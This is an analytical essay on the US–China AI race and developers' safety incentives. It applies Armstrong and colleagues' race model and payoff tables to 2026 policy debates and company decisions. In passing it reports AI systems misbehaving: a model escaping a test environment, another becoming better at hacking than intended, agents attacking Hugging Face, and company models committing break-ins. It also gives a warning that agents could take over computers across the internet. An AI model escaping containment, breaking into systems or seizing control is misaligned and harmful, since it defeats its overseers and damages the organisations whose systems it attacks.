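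Armstrong and colleagues left customers out of their model, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a developer regains part of the speed it gives up for safety, because customers might pay more for a careful product and so fund more chips, or because the safety work might itself improve the AI. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only *c* units, the second team has to cut its safety by Δ/*c* to overtake, and the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/(*ce*). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 1, halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. If *c* falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

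Some safety work probably pays for itself. David Sacks, who used to run AI policy for the Trump administration, said that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability was good business, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). He meant this as a criticism, arguing that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down by themselves and profit from it.

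Carelessness can also slow a developer down. Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The company also had to notify more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A developer that avoided these problems by working more slowly might finish just as soon.

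The case is weaker for safeguards that customers don't notice. An AI agent that reports its work honestly is a better product, but a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents doesn't help most customers and may occasionally frustrate chemists. So *c* is probably low for honesty and close to 1 for protection against misuse. If that is right, competition should improve reliability well before it improves protection against misuse. The evidence so far fits this, since hallucination rates fell sharply within a year while most Chinese releases still came without published safety results.

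Amodei also admits to a tension in his strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over the others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its competitors into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead other companies about how much that practice helps with recruitment.

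### When one side's mistake hurts both

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners on safety even though a disaster would hurt all of them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation. If both sides expect a 30% chance of disaster whoever builds the system, neither can avoid the risk by letting the other go first, so only the advantage of winning affects their decision.

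Firms have more reason to hold back if doing so reduces the total risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a pause to full speed, while safety research progresses at its own rate. They race when the danger from getting ahead of that research is low. At intermediate levels of danger, it is stable for both firms to race and also for both to hold back, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which summarises Fudenberg and Koh's work on this kind of race, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

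Faster safety research and more patient firms also make joint restraint easier. But even if safety research nearly keeps up with full-speed development, each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in the older model it was safer for capabilities to be unknown. The difference makes sense because firms that are holding back together need to notice if one of them speeds up, while a team in a single race has no joint restraint to protect. Publishing capabilities may therefore help rivals who are trying to stop racing, even though it may do harm while they are still racing.

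Two developers can also settle on either caution or carelessness when a disaster would mainly hurt whoever caused it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for such a game:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from being careful | 59 | 5.4 |
| Payoff from being careless, if no disaster follows | 121.6 | 68 |
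| Expected payoff from being careless, with a 70% chance of disaster | 36.5 | 20.4 |

With a 70% chance of disaster, the best choice is to match the rival's level of caution. Below about 52%, being careless is best whatever the rival does, and above about 92%, being careful is. The paper's experiment linked unsafe choices to falling behind.

### "China won't slow down"

American politicians responded to Amodei's proposal to slow down with the simplest version of the race argument, that the United States should stay ahead of China. Trump said the country was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said there could be no moratorium without losing the edge to China and that companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’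 is not real conflict*). *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that European governments also ruled out halting AI.

Developers make a more qualified version of the argument. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" and that democracies should avoid squandering their advantage in computing power. Amodei, in a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), argued that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, but that slowing down more could let those projects pull ahead. He also wants strict verification of any agreement with China.

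People in China make this argument too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, expects AI to match his programming ability within a year and isn't happy about it. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged training, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". After his post spread widely online, Zhang (2026) translated it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*.

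Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each side does better by racing, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the dilemma applies, partly on the grounds that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race too, so racing isn't a safe way to guard against that opponent.

How much better it is to win than to lose also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes that a racing country has an 85% chance of avoiding disaster, and values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − *W*. In the simplest case, two equal countries that both stop have an even chance of winning eventually, so each expects 1 − *W*/2. A country that raced alone and was certain to win would expect 0.85. Each country therefore does better if both stop than if it races alone, provided *W* is below 0.3, meaning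 that the loser keeps more than 70% of the winner's benefits. If the winner takes everything, racing alone is better.

### Could the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack thinks so because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could then match the Chinese laboratory's pace with about 29% of its chips and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the overall American advantage at ten to one and growing.

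America's advantage in chips hasn't kept Chinese models from catching up, however. Asia Society's paper estimated that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even though the United States had tightened its export controls in the meantime. Other estimates are longer. Parrack replies that a lead in models is fragile anyway if China can copy them or steal their weights, and that American laboratories could use a slower period to improve security.

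Bauschard questioned what the lead is supposed to achieve. A country can be ahead on model tests and behind in robots, factories or energy, and he thought Amodei had mostly asserted, rather than shown, that a better Chinese model would lead to military domination. He also cited a warning that if Beijing believed American companies were about to build human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan before their advantage became permanent. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a big lead lets the leader be careful because the follower can only try to overtake, but in reality the follower can also attack.

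The deadline is also open to question. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* noted that in early 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than nearly all humans in 2026 or 2027, while Anthropic's later scenarios are set in 2028. If the predicted decisive period keeps moving later, the claim that it is close is a weak reason to postpone safety work.

China's government also has its own reason to want control over AI, since it doesn't want systems that ignore instructions. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, argued that Beijing's rejection of Amodei's proposal probably reflected geopolitics and could change as Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. But Elmgren and colleagues concluded in 2025 that China treats the safety of the most advanced AI as less important than development and growth, so its government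 may want control but be unwilling to give up growth for it.

### Is slowing down a way to contain China?

Many Chinese commentators read the American debate differently. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb Chinese AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*).

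Qi, writing in the same newspaper, applied this reading to both sides of the American debate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, but predicted that no company would slow down itself. Stan reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and so would benefit from restrictions on them.

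Amodei's essay supports part of this. He asked Washington to keep refusing to sell China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and distillation. He wanted any slowdown to be small enough to preserve the American lead. Anthropic was already calling for tighter export controls in July, two months before the essay (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), so it didn't need a new worry about safety to want them.

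The request for export controls is poor evidence of motive either way. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead allows the leader to be safer, so someone who sincerely feared a disaster might also want to hold the rival back. The commentators therefore go too far if they conclude that the worry is fake. Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run is better evidence of motive, but a six-week delay at one company only weakly contradicts Ma Jihua's prediction.

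Containment could still reduce safety. If export controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.375. Amodei's plan combines cooperation with export controls, so its effect on safety depends on how much the controls anger China, which he doesn't estimate in his essays.

### What made Chinese developers act

In the second half of 2026, Chinese developers began to delay the release of weights, publish results and adopt stricter policies. Foreign pressure could explain this, especially for DeepSeek, which published an outside assessment and a risk policy within two months of the US ban in October. But the foreign restrictions of early 2025 had not led to similar changes by December 2025, perhaps because they mostly concerned data and Chinese law.

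The House chairmen's report and Tencent's system card for Hy4 both came out on November 20, but Tencent had already promised the card on November 4, so the report can't have caused the promise. The House inquiry had been running since spring, though, and may have influenced Tencent before the report came out.

Foreign examples clearly shaped what Chinese organisations did. They modelled commitments on Seoul's, and Elmgren and colleagues noted that Shanghai AI Laboratory used the UK institute's testing software. These examples explain the form of the measures better than their timing. China's AI safety association, which started in February 2025, had no dedicated staff or budget that autumn and worked mainly on diplomacy, so it probably didn't put much pressure on developers.

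China's binding rules mainly cover content, so they don't explain developers' new measures against cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers may have been preparing for China's planned AI law. That would fit the timing as well as foreign pressure does, and the companies have published nothing that would help readers tell which explanation is right.

Changes in safety effort are most clearly linked to problems developers found in their own models. MiniMax strengthened its defences after M4 escaped from a test environment, and Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights after the model became better at hacking than intended. Each company was responding to a specific problem, so the link doesn't rest on timing alone. Z.AI acted in August, before the calls for a slowdown in September and the breaches at South Korean banks. The OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July may have influenced Z.AI, but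 the problem with its own model was enough reason to act.

There is little evidence about how customers affect developers' safety efforts. The American companies in the House report did not choose Chinese models for their safety. Tencent, which was unusually open about its tests, earns most of its revenue in China. A better test would compare developers that depend on foreign customers with those that don't, to see which group published safety results first.

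### Did American restraint depend on being ahead?

Anthropic's record fits the race model at first sight. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was winning the race when it called for a slower pace. It was preparing to sell shares, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was beating OpenAI. A leader that is far enough ahead can be cautious without losing its lead, and it also gains the most if the rankings stay as they are.

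Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own, but Amodei made limits on the pace of development conditional on coordination among companies in democratic countries, and made global limits conditional on verified cooperation with China. He wrote that coordination would give developers time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. Fudan University published an analysis describing Anthropic's earlier proposal for a pause as conditional and collective, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

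Anthropic then went further than these conditions required by delaying a training run on its own. This put the US lead over China at little risk, because the delay was short compared with most estimates of that lead and OpenAI and Google were free to continue.

In a pure race, a company that is behind should be more tempted to release a flawed model. OpenAI fits this pattern less well. Karpf considered it behind Anthropic in September, yet it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. OpenAI had commercial reasons to cancel, but the decision at least shows that a company that is behind doesn't always release a flawed model.

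The race model has more trouble explaining the trend. In 2026, the American lead over China (Δ) was shrinking and hostility between the two countries' developers (*e*) was high. If that hostility persists as the lead shrinks, Δ/*e* should fall, and safety effort with it. But American developers cancelled and delayed more models than they had the year before. This doesn't show that total safety effort rose, because a company can delay one model and cut corners on another, but the formula gives no reason to expect the increase in cancellations and delays.

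Amodei's own explanation, a growing sense of danger, is better. He said AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the whole internet. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a higher hazard makes joint restraint more likely even if the firms are no friendlier to each other. Amodei added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

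The timing doesn't reveal the companies' motives either. The attack on Hugging Face caused fear, but it also drew the attention of lawmakers and state attorneys general. Anthropic published its first essay while it was preparing to sell shares. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also signed a call for tools to slow development deliberately, according to Leicht and Singer. Any of these pressures could have influenced a chief executive who didn't believe in the danger. What the companies do after a year with a close rival but no major incident would be better evidence of their motives.

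### How accusations can make both sides less safe

In the race model, the second team's enmity limits how cautious the leader can be, because the second team decides whether to overtake. If American developers lead, how much care they take over safety therefore depends partly on how Chinese developers feel about an American victory. An accusation that offends Chinese developers can make it riskier for American developers to take time over safety.

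Liu Shengyu's post illustrates those feelings. He wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI cheaply and openly, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control it. One engineer's views may not represent those of others in Chinese AI, but Zhang reported that the post went viral.

Doubts about a rival's competence have a similar effect. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level should be 0.4. Suppose the second team comes to believe, through no fault of the leader, that only half of the leader's safety is real. Letting the leader win then looks half as attractive, and the second team will overtake unless the leader cuts its safety level to about 0.27. A rise in enmity to 0.75 would have the same effect.

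A developer's beliefs about its rival matter just as much in the game where each side does best by copying the other. With a 70% chance of disaster from carelessness, caution is the better choice only if a developer thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be careful too. If a false report lowers that estimate from 60% to 30%, a developer that would have been careful becomes careless. Its rival may then see this and conclude that its own suspicions were right.

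Both countries have supplied such reports. Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing". He published this three days after Anthropic finished disclosing four break-ins by its own models. His contrast had some basis, because Chinese safety research was less developed than American research, but it was too flattering to American companies. Ma Jihua's claim that no American company would really slow down has the same effect in China, where it gives developers a reason not to slow down either.

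Some accusations are true, and keeping quiet about them would also be dangerous. A warning about a particular model does less damage than one about a whole country's industry, and updating the warning when the results change also limits the damage.
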